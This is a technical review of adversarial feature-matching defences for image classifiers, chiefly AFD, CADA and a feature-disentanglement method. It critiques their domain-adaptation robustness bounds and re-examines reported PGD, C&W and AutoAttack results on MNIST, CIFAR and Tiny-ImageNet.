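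The aim is to remove whatever distinguishes one attack from another, in the hope that the remaining features will also hold up against attacks not used in training. Another loss term pulls the features for every attack toward the same Gaussian distribution. The first discriminator does not measure the gap between clean and perturbed features, so matching the attacks to each other would not be enough to close it. The decoder's losses address this gap. One penalises pixel differences between the restored image and the original, and another comes from a second discriminator that compares restored images with natural ones.

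Wang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, keep the information about perturbations but separate it from the other features. Three encoders split each image's features into robust, non-robust and domain-specific parts. A single discriminator tries to tell clean images from perturbed ones using each part. The robust and non-robust encoders learn to fool the discriminator, while the domain-specific encoder learns to help it.

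Other losses determine what each part contains. The robust features of an image and its perturbed version should point in the same direction and predict the correct class. The non-robust features should predict the correct class for the clean image and a wrong one for the perturbed image. To keep the encoders from discarding information, another network must reconstruct the original features from all three parts. A penalty also discourages overlap between the parts.

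If the non-robust features predict the right class for clean images and a wrong one for perturbed images, the two sets of features must differ within each class. This conflicts with the encoder's other objective, which is to make the two sets indistinguishable to the discriminator. The encoder can do both only because the discriminator does not receive the label, so perturbed images of one class can take on the non-robust features of clean images from another. Wang and colleagues' method therefore relies on a limitation that AFD removes with its class-conditional discriminator.

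## Whether matching feature distributions guarantees correct classification

Training against a discriminator brings the perturbed features $P$ closer to the clean features $Q$, but this does not guarantee that the classifier labels perturbed images correctly. An attack can make the classifier wrong on every image without changing the overall distribution of features. For this reason, the theorem from domain adaptation that Bashivan and colleagues use does not show, as they conclude, that AFD lowers an upper bound on the error under attack. Matching the features within each class does limit the error, but only for the attack that produced the perturbed features.

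### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers trained on labelled data from a source domain and then applied to a target domain. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on current users' email and then used for a new user. In AFD, the clean images are the source and the perturbed images are the target.

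Let $h$ be a classifier that acts on features, with error rate $R_Q(h)$ on clean features and $R_P(h)$ on perturbed ones. The theorem is

$$R_P(h) \;\le\; R_Q(h) + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) + \lambda^*, \qquad \lambda^* = \min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}} \big[R_Q(h') + R_P(h')\big].$$

Half the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-distance is the largest difference between $P$ and $Q$ in how often two classifiers from $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. The joint error $\lambda^*$ is the smallest sum of error rates on the two domains that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves.

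The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the classifier with the smallest joint error. Wherever $h$ errs on a perturbed feature vector, either $h^*$ errs too or the two classifiers disagree, so

$$R_P(h) \le R_P(h^*) + P[h \ne h^*].$$

By the definition of the distance, $P[h\ne h^*]$ exceeds $Q[h\ne h^*]$ by at most half the distance. On clean features, the two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them errs, so $Q[h\ne h^*] \le R_Q(h) + R_Q(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the theorem. Ben-David and colleagues state it for two classes, but the same steps work for any number of classes.

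The full version estimates the distance from $m$ samples of each domain and adds a term for the sampling error,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2k\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $k$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ are, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. Bashivan and colleagues leave this term out. For linear two-class classifiers on 512 features, $k$ is 513, and with 50,000 images and $\delta=0.05$ the term is about 1.9. Since no error rate exceeds 1, the complete bound would then say nothing. Worst-case terms of this kind are usually far too pessimistic for neural networks, though, and the argument has problems that more data would not solve.

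### AFD's argument

Bashivan and colleagues reason as follows:

1. The error under attack is at most the clean error, plus half the distance between clean and perturbed features, plus a constant.
2. The discriminator's accuracy provides an estimate of the distance.
3. AFD lowers the clean error and the estimated distance, and so lowers an upper bound on the error under attack.
4. Standard adversarial training lowers only a lower bound on this error, because its attack finds the highest loss only approximately. AFD should therefore hold up better against stronger attacks and attacks that it did not train on.

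Ben-David and colleagues developed the theorem for target domains with few or no labels, where the target error can't be measured directly. AFD has the label of every perturbed image, so it could measure and lower $R_P(h)$ for its training attack without using the theorem's bound. Bashivan and colleagues concede that training directly on target samples would intuitively be the best way to raise accuracy in the target domain. The bound is useful to them only if it gives a reason to expect better results under attacks not used in training.

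### Swapped classes

The class swap that defeats a discriminator without labels also makes the bound useless. In that example, two equally large classes sit at $-0.5$ and $+0.5$, and an attacker with a budget of $\epsilon = 1$ moves each class to the other's position. The distance between $P$ and $Q$ is then zero, but a classifier that makes no errors on clean features gets every perturbed image wrong.

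The theorem still holds, because $\lambda^*$ is 1. At each of the two points, the clean and perturbed features belong to different classes, so any classifier gets exactly one of them wrong. The bound is $0 + 0 + 1 = 1$, which is correct but allows any error rate.

If the feature is simply the input, this example is unfair to the defence, since an attacker who can turn one class into the other leaves no robust classifier to find. Real adversarial perturbations leave the original class recognisable. Adding a second pixel makes the example more realistic. Let the images of one class be $(-2, -0.5)$ and those of the other $(2, 0.5)$, again with $\epsilon=1$. The attacker can reverse the sign of the second pixel but not of the first, so a robust classifier exists. Compare two feature maps:

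| | Feature is the second pixel | Feature is the sign of the first pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0% | 0% |
| Distance between $P$ and $Q$ | 0 | 0 |
| Joint error $\lambda^*$ | 1 | 0 |
| Error under attack | 100% | 0% |

The two terms that AFD lowers are zero for both maps, so only the joint error differs. In their argument for AFD, Bashivan and colleagues treat this error as constant with respect to $h$, which is correct for a fixed feature map. But AFD trains the feature map, which can move the joint error anywhere between its smallest and largest possible values.

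Bashivan and colleagues also assume that some function of the features gives the correct class for both clean and perturbed images. If $\mathcal{H}$ contained such a function, $\lambda^*$ would be zero, and matched distributions would imply equal error rates. However, such a function exists only if no perturbed image has the same features as a clean image of another class. Ensuring this is a large part of a defence's purpose, so they assume much of what they need to prove. The assumption is false when the feature is the second pixel.

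### Results on invariant representations

Two groups working on domain adaptation published similar counterexamples in 2019. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) uses a source uniform on the interval from $-1$ to 0 and a target uniform on the interval from 1 to 2. One classifier is perfect on both, so $\lambda^*$, the lowest joint error a single classifier can achieve, is zero. A feature map shifts both domains onto the interval from 0 to 1, where their distributions coincide but their labels are opposite. Any classifier's source and target errors now sum to 1, so lowering one raises the other. Zhao and colleagues also proved a bound that replaces $\lambda^*$ with the average difference between the two domains' labelling functions. After the shift, this difference is also 1.

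Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give an example in which matching feature distributions does not guarantee correct classification. Each point has two coordinates, and the sign of the second determines the label. The first coordinate has the opposite sign to the second in the source and the same sign in the target. A feature map that keeps only one coordinate, whichever it is, gives zero source error and identical feature distributions in the two domains. In the target, a classifier trained on the source is always right if it uses the second coordinate and always wrong if it uses the first.

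They also proved that restricting $\mathcal{H}$ to classifiers that use one particular feature map can reduce the distance but can never reduce the joint error $\lambda^*$. Training that selects a feature map for its small distance may therefore raise $\lambda^*$, which the training objective does not include.

If the feature map is fixed, $\lambda^*$ is unknown. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) explains why letting $\mathcal{H}$ contain every network that training might produce, with all their different feature maps, makes the bound useless when the feature map can be any function and the two domains do not overlap. Two feature maps can each match the distributions perfectly and still lead to classifiers that agree on every source input and disagree on every target input, so the distance in the bound is at its maximum.

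Recent theory still has this problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that matching cannot make the target error small if the best shared classifier is bad. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) adds that the source error and the distance depend on the same learned features, so a network can lower the source error with shortcuts that increase the distance. The second pixel in the example above is also a shortcut, since it predicts the class of clean images perfectly but an attacker can reverse it. However, that shortcut raises the joint error while the distance stays at zero.

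Matching features also forces errors when the classes have different shares in the two domains. This well-known limit does not affect these defences, because a perturbed image keeps its label, so adversarial training leaves the shares unchanged. When the shares do differ, for example when a class makes up 50% of the source and 80% of the target, a classifier with matched features predicts that class equally often in both domains, so its two error rates must add up to at least 30%. Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound of this kind. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls matching methods "fundamentally flawed" when class shares differ.

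Zhao and colleagues also trained digit classifiers with a discriminator and found that target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving. They attribute the fall to differences in class proportions between their datasets, so this result is not good evidence against AFD.

The joint error $\lambda^*$ is also more of a concern in adversarial training because an attacker chooses the target domain to raise the classifier's loss. This tends to move the features of one class to where the classifier expects another, which makes $\lambda^*$ large. By contrast, Ben-David and colleagues regard a small $\lambda^*$ as the most relevant case for domain adaptation, which is reasonable for spam filtering, since users mostly agree on what counts as spam.

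### An upper bound for one attack

The second step of AFD's argument comes from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014). Ganin and Lempitsky state that the discriminator must be able to represent every disagreement between two classifiers. They suggest meeting this condition with two copies of the classifier side by side, followed by a small network that learns the exclusive-or of their outputs. Bashivan and colleagues omit the condition and use the same symbol, $\mathcal{H}$, for classifiers and discriminators.

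In practice, AFD probably meets the condition. Its classifier is a single linear layer on top of the features, and Ben-David and colleagues note that a threshold network with two hidden units can represent the disagreement between two linear two-class classifiers. With ten classes, the disagreement depends on comparisons within two sets of ten linear scores, and three layers with 512 units each should easily be able to represent it.

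It is harder to ensure that the discriminator is optimal, and a suboptimal one underestimates the distance between the feature distributions. AFD therefore minimises the clean error plus a distance estimate that may be too low, and it ignores $\lambda^*$. This sum need not be an upper bound on the adversarial error, even for the training attack.

Even if the estimate were exact and $\lambda^*$ were zero, the bound would cover only one attack. Let $P_a$ be the perturbed features that an attack $a$ produces. The true robust error is the largest $R_{P_a}(h)$ over all attacks that stay within the ball. Standard adversarial training lowers $R_{P_a}(h)$ for its training attack, and AFD lowers an upper bound on the same quantity. If a classifier errs on 40% of images under the training attack and 60% under the strongest possible attack, then 45% is a valid upper bound on the training-attack error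 but is 15 points below the true robust error. Bashivan and colleagues' contrast between a lower bound for adversarial training and an upper bound for AFD therefore fails, because the two bounds refer to different errors.

Bashivan and colleagues also give an informal reason to expect robustness to other attacks. AFD's feature map is trained against a discriminator instead of to lower the loss on particular adversarial examples, so the benefit might extend to any perturbation that the same discriminator could detect. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, and only experiments can test it. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees robustness to attacks they did not test.

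### Matching class by class

Hou and colleagues observed in their work on CADA that a discriminator without class information does not guarantee that perturbed images of the same class end up near each other in feature space. AFD's discriminator receives the class label, which gives a better guarantee than the one Bashivan and colleagues cite.

Let class $y$ make up a share $\pi_y$ of the images, with clean features $Q_y$ and perturbed features $P_y$. The classifier errs on a feature vector of this class if $h(v) \ne y$. This is a single event, and its probabilities under $P_y$ and $Q_y$ cannot differ by more than the total variation distance (TV) between them. Averaging over the classes gives

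$$R_P(h) \;\le\; R_Q(h) + \sum_y \pi_y\,\mathrm{TV}(P_y,Q_y).$$

This bound has no joint error term and places no condition on $\mathcal{H}$. Under the swap, the total variation within each class is 1, so the bound correctly allows for an error rate of up to 100%.

To express the guarantee in terms of the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS), let $M$ be the even mixture of $P_y$ and $Q_y$. Pinsker's inequality states that $\mathrm{KL}(P_y\|M) \ge 2\,\mathrm{TV}(P_y,M)^2$. The distance from $P_y$ to the mixture is half the distance from $P_y$ to $Q_y$, so the right-hand side is $\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}(P_y,Q_y)^2$. The same holds for $Q_y$, and therefore $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{JS}}$. Since the average of square roots is at most the square root of the average,

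$$R_P(h) \;\le\; R_Q(h) + \sqrt{2J}, \qquad J = \sum_y \pi_y\,\mathrm{JS}(P_y,Q_y).$$

$J$ is the quantity that an optimal class-conditional discriminator measures. Because of the square root, it has to be very small for the guarantee to be useful:

| Largest possible rise in error | $J$ | Best discriminator's loss (chance: 0.6931) | Best discriminator's accuracy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 points | 0.051 | 0.642 | 66% |
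| 10 points | 0.005 | 0.688 | 55% |
| 5 points | 0.00125 | 0.6919 | 52.5% |
| 1 point | 0.00005 | 0.6931 | 50.5% |

The first row uses the divergence from the earlier example with two feature values. Limiting the rise to 5 points requires a divergence of 0.00125, where the best discriminator's loss is barely distinguishable from chance. A weak discriminator would have a similar loss even if the features were far apart.

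The guarantee can also be much too pessimistic, because a tiny shift off the surface where clean features lie raises the total variation distance to 1 without changing any label. Matching the feature distributions within each class is therefore sufficient for robustness to an attack, but not necessary.

The argument also gives a simple check on a trained discriminator. Consider the rule "call a feature vector perturbed if the classifier gets it wrong". A class-conditional discriminator has the information to apply this rule, because it receives both the features and the label. On equal numbers of clean and perturbed features, the rule's accuracy is

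$$\tfrac12\big(1 + R_P(h) - R_Q(h)\big).$$

With a clean error of 14% and an error of 41% under attack, the rule is right 63.5% of the time. A trained discriminator that is less accurate than this can't be the best one, and it underestimates the distance. This formula also gives a reason to expect some link between the distance and the rise in error, and Bashivan and colleagues looked for such a link in their experiments.

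In ordinary domain adaptation, matching class by class is difficult because the target labels are missing. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025) describes a substitute that relies on estimated labels with some error rate, and states that its analysis of the matching does not by itself guarantee a lower target error. Adversarial training avoids the difficulty of missing labels.

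### What matching leaves open for individual images

Even perfect matching within each class limits only how many images the classifier gets wrong under a given attack, not which ones. Suppose a class has 20 images, one of which the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Suppose also that there are 19 possible attacks, each of which swaps this image's features with those of a different image and leaves the rest alone. None of these attacks changes the distribution of the class's features, so the error under each one stays at 5%. But an attacker can choose a different attack for each image, giving every image the features that the classifier gets wrong and raising the error to 100%.

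This combined attack is also within the ball, and it changes the feature distribution because all 20 images now have the same features. A discriminator trained on it would detect the change. The guarantee therefore depends on how close the training attack comes to the worst attack in the ball. AFD perturbs each image to raise that image's classification loss, which is the right aim, but a weak search could miss the dangerous perturbations and still produce well-matched features.

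### Pairing each image with its perturbed version

A stricter approach compares each image only with its own perturbed version and penalises the average distance between their features:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\|f(x)-f(x')\|\big].$$

Pairing implies matching, because moving each clean feature vector to its perturbed counterpart is one way of transporting $Q$ into $P$. The Wasserstein distance between $Q$ and $P$ is therefore at most $S$, and the same is true within each class. The reverse does not hold, since each of the 19 attacks above leaves the distribution unchanged but makes $S$ positive by moving the features of two images.

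If $S$ is zero for the worst perturbation of each image, every label stays the same throughout the ball, as it does when the penalty in TRADES is zero.

Class-by-class matching is a looser requirement than pairing, but it may have an advantage. Features may describe details such as an animal's pose or the background, which vary within a class and don't affect the label. If a perturbation gives one picture of a cat the features of another cat, the classifier still answers correctly. Class-by-class matching allows this change, whereas pairing penalises it. A network with limited capacity might therefore lose less clean accuracy with class-by-class matching.

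Bashivan and colleagues tested a pairing penalty on MNIST by adding $S$ to the classification loss. Accuracy under attack reached only about 80%, and robustness generalised poorly to stronger attacks and to attacks unseen in training. They suggest that directly forcing features to be similar may not generalise as well as training against a discriminator. However, TRADES also compares each image with its perturbed version, and it reached 94.8% under PGD on MNIST in the same paper, close to the 95.7% of standard AFD. The poor result therefore probably comes from this particular penalty rather than from pairing in general.

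Johansson and colleagues argue that matching distributions is "often a far too strict requirement". They say the source only needs to cover the target, meaning that target features appear where there are enough source features to learn from. For a defence, this would mean that perturbed features of a class may fall anywhere that clean features of the same class do, in any proportion. This is enough if the classifier makes no errors on clean images. If it does make errors, coverage would still let an attacker move every image of the class to the few places where the classifier is already wrong, whereas matching the proportions would prevent this.

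### Bounds that include the worst case

Recent theory deals with the dependence on a single attack by putting the worst perturbation into the distance itself. Yang, Lee and Kim (2025), in *TAROT*, consider a network that must be robust in a target domain without labels. They define the robust disparity between a reference classifier $g$ and the network's classifier $h$, both of which act on images:

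$$\mathrm{disp}^{\mathrm{rob}}(g,h) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{g(x)\ne h(x')\}\Big].$$

The robust disparity between $h$ and $g$ is the share of images for which some perturbation makes $h$ disagree with what $g$ predicts for the unperturbed image. The distance between the domains is the largest difference, over all choices of $g$, between the robust disparity in the target domain and the ordinary disagreement in the source domain. The theorem uses a margin loss, which also counts correct predictions that are close to the boundary. The robust error in the target is at most the ordinary source error plus this distance plus a joint error.

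The joint error in this bound is measured only on unperturbed images, so an attack cannot raise it. If the source and target are the same set of clean images, as in an ordinary defence, the joint error is twice the error of the best ordinary classifier, which is small for most image datasets. In the two-pixel example with the second pixel as the feature, the joint error falls from 1 to 0 and the distance rises from 0 to 1, so the failure now appears in the distance, which training can reduce.

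This solution replaces distribution matching with a form of pairing, since the robust disparity compares the prediction for each perturbed image with a prediction for the image it came from. A discriminator that receives only two collections of features cannot compute this disparity, because its input does not indicate which perturbed features belong to which clean image.

Yang and colleagues' version for finite samples also contains a term that grows with how much the network's scores can change for a given change in the image. They use this term to explain why their method works better when it starts from an already robust network.

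*Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025) still uses the older approach. It bounds the combined clean and adversarial error in the target domain using the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-distance, and assumes that the ideal joint error is sufficiently small.

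## Experiments on robustness to attacks not used in training

If matching features with a discriminator lowers the error under any attack, a classifier trained against one attack should also resist others. Bashivan and colleagues tested AFD against nine attacks and concluded that it does resist attacks not used in training. Its Wasserstein version did best under most of them, but on CIFAR-10 it no longer led under AutoAttack, the strongest of the nine. Similarly, other methods that align clean and perturbed features show large gains under PGD but much smaller ones under AutoAttack, when tested against it.

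### How AFD was tested

Bashivan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), shrinking the Tiny-ImageNet images to 32×32 pixels to save time. They compared AFD with an undefended network, their own implementation of standard adversarial training, and TRADES trained with its official code. They trained all the defended networks against only one attack, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, with $\epsilon = 0.3$ on MNIST, 0.031 on the two CIFAR datasets and 0.016 on Tiny-ImageNet.

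The test attacks were:

- PGD under three distances: $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ (the Euclidean length of the change) and $\ell_1$ (the sum of all pixel changes);
- FGSM and the momentum iterative method (MIM), which carries over part of the gradient from one step to the next;
- DeepFool, DDN and C&W, which look for small perturbations that change the label;
- AutoAttack.

The experiments test each attack at several strengths, and the table gives accuracy in percent at one strength per attack. PGD and AutoAttack use an $\ell_\infty$ budget about equal to the one used in training, and C&W uses an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.

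| Dataset | Method | Clean | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 99.4 | 95.7 | 92.8 | 90.0 |
| | TRADES | 99.1 | 94.8 | 90.1 | 88.7 |
| | AFD, standard | 99.2 | 95.7 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| | AFD, Wasserstein | 99.1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 85.9 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 36.1 |
| | TRADES | 81.9 | 53.3 | 40.2 | 43.5 |
| | AFD, standard | 86.8 | 44.4 | 50.9 | 34.5 |
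| | AFD, Wasserstein | 86.0 | 59.4 | 62.4 | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 56.5 | 18.5 | 17.7 | 18.3 |
| | TRADES | 60.3 | 25.1 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| | AFD, standard | 61.0 | 18.1 | 21.5 | 16.3 |
| | AFD, Wasserstein | 58.9 | 22.4 | 25.3 | 18.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Adversarial training | 43.8 | 12.6 | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| | TRADES | 37.7 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 12.6 |
| | AFD, Wasserstein | 47.7 | 11.5 | 5.9 | 9.5 |

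### The gap between PGD and AutoAttack

On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein version of AFD is 6 points more accurate than TRADES under PGD but 6 points less accurate under AutoAttack. Both attacks search the same ball around each image, so the difference comes from how well they search. The Wasserstein version's accuracy is 22 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so AutoAttack finds adversarial examples that PGD misses for at least 22% of the test images. That is more than a third of the images on which PGD fails. The drop from PGD to AutoAttack is 4 points for adversarial training and 10 points for both TRADES and standard AFD.

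Bashivan and colleagues expected AFD to be more robust than adversarial training to stronger attacks and to attacks not used in training. AutoAttack tests this claim because it is both. Under AutoAttack, the Wasserstein version of AFD is only 1.2 points better than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and standard AFD is 1.7 points worse. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, neither version beats adversarial training, and TRADES is about 3 points ahead of the better version. The small differences may be due to chance, because Bashivan and colleagues state that they did not repeat many of the runs.

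AFD provides some real robustness. Under AutoAttack, the undefended CIFAR-10 network misclassifies every image, while the Wasserstein version classifies 37.3% correctly, even though its linear layer was trained only on clean images. Feature matching must therefore have moved the features of many perturbed images back to where the linear layer classifies them correctly. On Tiny-ImageNet, AFD matches the accuracy of adversarial training under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is 4 points higher.

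Bashivan and colleagues summarised each attack over all its strengths by plotting accuracy against $\epsilon$ and computing the area under the curve, scaled so that a network with perfect accuracy at every strength would score 1.

| Dataset | Attack | Adversarial training | TRADES | AFD, standard | AFD, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| | AutoAttack | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
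| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| | AutoAttack | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| | AutoAttack | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | 0.10 |
| | AutoAttack | 0.14 | 0.16 | – | 0.15 |

Areas can only be compared within a row, because the range of strengths differs between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein version has the largest area for eight of the nine attacks, all except AutoAttack. It leads on six attacks on CIFAR-100 and four on Tiny-ImageNet.

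The AutoAttack areas also make the networks look more alike than they are, because clean accuracy adds a similar amount to every network's score. The undefended CIFAR-10 network scores 0.12 even though its accuracy is zero at the training budget. Its clean accuracy alone contributes $0.95 \times 4/32 = 0.12$ when straight lines connect the tested strengths of 0, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255.

By the same straight-line rule, the Wasserstein version's area of 0.56 under PGD on CIFAR-10 requires an accuracy of at least 45% at $\epsilon = 16/255$, assuming that accuracy never rises with attack strength. Its area of 0.24 under AutoAttack limits accuracy at that strength to 12%. The gap therefore grows to at least 33 points at twice the training budget, and most of AFD's apparent resistance to stronger $\ell_\infty$ perturbations disappears when a better attack searches for them.

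Gradient masking is a likely explanation. AutoAttack may also search longer than 20-step PGD, but the baselines were tested against the same two attacks and lost much less accuracy. Bashivan and colleagues report only AutoAttack's combined score, so it is unclear whether the gradient-free attack or one of the others caused most of the accuracy loss.

Their black-box tests did not reveal the problem. The Wasserstein version had 84.7% accuracy on adversarial examples made for the undefended network. In a separate test, AFD had 66.5% accuracy on examples made for the TRADES network. Both attacks were weaker than white-box PGD, as expected for a network with useful gradients. But examples transferred from another network are often weak attacks, so this comparison can miss gradient masking that AutoAttack exposes.

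AFD's gains under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks are the most direct evidence that it generalises to new threat models, because these perturbations lie outside the training ball. On CIFAR-10, its area under the curve for $\ell_2$ PGD is 0.54, compared with 0.22 for TRADES and 0.20 for adversarial training. However, these gains are harder to judge because Bashivan and colleagues used AutoAttack only in the $\ell_\infty$ ball. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ results therefore rest on attacks that depend on gradients, like the one that overstated $\ell_\infty$ robustness.

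### Were the baselines strong enough?

Bashivan and colleagues re-trained their baselines, which scored lower than the published results they list for comparison. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, adversarial training scored 40.1% in their runs, compared with 45.8% as published, and TRADES scored 53.3%, compared with 56.6%.

Two later papers give AutoAttack scores for the same baselines, also with ResNet-18. *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports 43.7% for adversarial training and 48.5% for TRADES. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports 46.7% and 47.6%. Bashivan and colleagues' baselines are lower, by 8 to 11 points for adversarial training and 4 to 5 points for TRADES. AFD's Wasserstein version scored 37.3%, which is below all four scores in the later papers.

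Different training schedules may explain part of this. Wang, Ye and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD, which avoids any loss of robustness late in training. Bashivan and colleagues' evaluation may also have been harsher. Their TRADES network matches Zhou and colleagues' under PGD, at 53.3%, but scores 5 points lower under AutoAttack. If so, comparisons with other papers would also understate AFD's robustness. Comparisons within the AFD paper would still hold, and in those AFD scores below a weak TRADES baseline under AutoAttack on every dataset except MNIST.

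### Does a smaller distance mean more robustness?

Bashivan and colleagues checked whether the discriminator's distance estimate predicts the gap between a network's clean and adversarial error. In their CIFAR-10 plots, which use a single discriminator for all attacks and strengths, the estimated distance and the error gap rise together, even for attacks not used to train AFD.

This suggests that different attacks move the features in ways that one discriminator can recognise, but it does not show that reducing the distance reduces the error. A class-conditional discriminator could produce the same pattern by learning only to detect misclassified images, because its distance estimate would then be exactly twice the error gap, and a stronger attack would raise both. A better test would compare several networks under the same strong attack to see whether those with a smaller distance make fewer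 errors.

The comparison with the pairing penalty, which reached only about 80% on MNIST, is closer to a causal test because it varies the training method. But it shows only that one simple penalty did worse than AFD on an easy dataset.

Bashivan and colleagues also measured how far an attack moves the features relative to their length, $\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2/\|f(x)\|_2$. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, AFD's features moved less than those of the other networks over a wide range of attack strengths. The perturbations came from PGD, so on CIFAR-10 this measurement has the same weakness as the accuracy under PGD. If PGD misses the dangerous perturbations, the features will seem more stable than they are.

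Their last analysis concerns the number of dimensions that the features use. They counted the principal components, the independent directions of variation, needed to explain 99% of the variance over the test set. The main text gives 6, 9 and 76 components for AFD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the table in the appendix gives 9, 12 and 304:

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
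| Undefended | 9 | 70 | 376 |
| Adversarial training | 9 | 75 | 440 |
| TRADES | 14 | 70 | 339 |
| AFD, appendix | 9 | 12 | 304 |
| AFD, main text | 6 | 9 | 76 |

In both sets of numbers, AFD's features are much more compact on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, they are either much or only slightly more compact, depending on which number is right.

Compact features are consistent with successful matching within each class. If every image's features collapsed to the centre of its class, ten classes would need at most nine dimensions, which is close to AFD's result on CIFAR-10. But compactness is not enough for robustness, since the undefended MNIST network also uses only nine dimensions and has zero accuracy under PGD.

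### Class-aware domain adaptation

Hou and colleagues reported even larger gains for CADA, the 2020 method whose discriminator also predicts the class of perturbed images. They trained a small LeNet network on MNIST and a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using PGD for the perturbations. The tests consisted of FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random starting point. They also ran black-box versions, which used a separately trained copy of the network to create the adversarial examples. For the CIFAR datasets, the white-box results in percent at $\epsilon = 0.031$ were:

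| Dataset | Method | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 86.3 | 63.1 | 33.2 | 49.0 |
| | TRADES | 84.2 | 69.5 | 40.5 | 54.9 |
| | CADA | 86.6 | 73.9 | 71.3 | 71.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 57.6 | 33.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 |
| | TRADES | 59.3 | 36.5 | 25.9 | 29.3 |
| | CADA | 67.8 | 41.7 | 26.7 | 29.4 |

Hou and colleagues argue that CADA generalises across attacks because its scores under BIM and PGD on CIFAR-10 are similar, while the baselines do much worse under BIM. But BIM and PGD are nearly the same attack, and PGD's random start alone should not change a baseline's accuracy by 14 to 16 points.

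The paper's formula for BIM may explain why this attack hurts the baselines more than PGD does. The formula clips each iterate to within $\epsilon$ of itself instead of within $\epsilon$ of the original image, which has no effect. If the code does the same, twenty steps of 0.003, the step size used in training, could change a pixel by 0.06, almost twice the stated budget. That would also make CADA's result suspicious, because it would have dropped by only 0.3 points under nearly double the budget. If the code clipped correctly, the baselines' results remain unexplained.

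On CIFAR-10, CADA's accuracy under PGD is 73.8% at $\epsilon = 4/255$ and only 2.2 points lower at $\epsilon = 8/255$. The clean accuracies are almost identical, so both scores may well come from the same network. Such a small drop is also what one would expect if the attack were failing for reasons other than the network's robustness.

CADA's 71.6% is also far above what later methods achieve. The best ResNet-18 result under 100-step PGD on CIFAR-10 in *Robust Alignment* is 53.9%. On CIFAR-100, CADA beats TRADES by only 0.1 points under PGD, although its clean accuracy is 8.5 points higher.

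Hou and colleagues also trained versions with only part of the discriminator. Predicting the class of perturbed images and matching the two domains each improved accuracy under attack, and combining them worked best. The version with only matching was more stable across BIM and PGD and did not need the labels of the perturbed images. This is some evidence that matching helps by itself, but without AutoAttack results we can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

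### Separating robust from non-robust features

Wang and colleagues used AutoAttack to test their 2023 method, which splits each image's features into robust, non-robust and domain-specific parts. They varied the training attack from batch to batch, with a budget between 8 and 12 on the 0–255 scale and 8 to 32 PGD steps, to try to cover attacks not used in training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged over five runs was 58.0% under PGD and 53.6% under AutoAttack. TRADES scored 52.8% and 52.7%, so the method's lead was 5.2 points under PGD but only 0.9 under AutoAttack.

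Evaluating with PGD alone can make a less robust model look more robust. When Wang and colleagues trained against a version of PGD that used AutoAttack's rescaling-invariant loss, accuracy under ordinary PGD rose from 58.0% to 63.3%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 53.6% to 48.3%.

The paper gives three reasons to think that its method does not mask gradients. Accuracy falls slightly, from 58.4% to 57.8%, when PGD takes 100 steps instead of 10. Accuracy is 83.3% under a black-box attack and 80.2% under SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, so both attacks are weaker than PGD. The black-box test is weak evidence here because AFD passed a similar one, and the AutoAttack result is better evidence.

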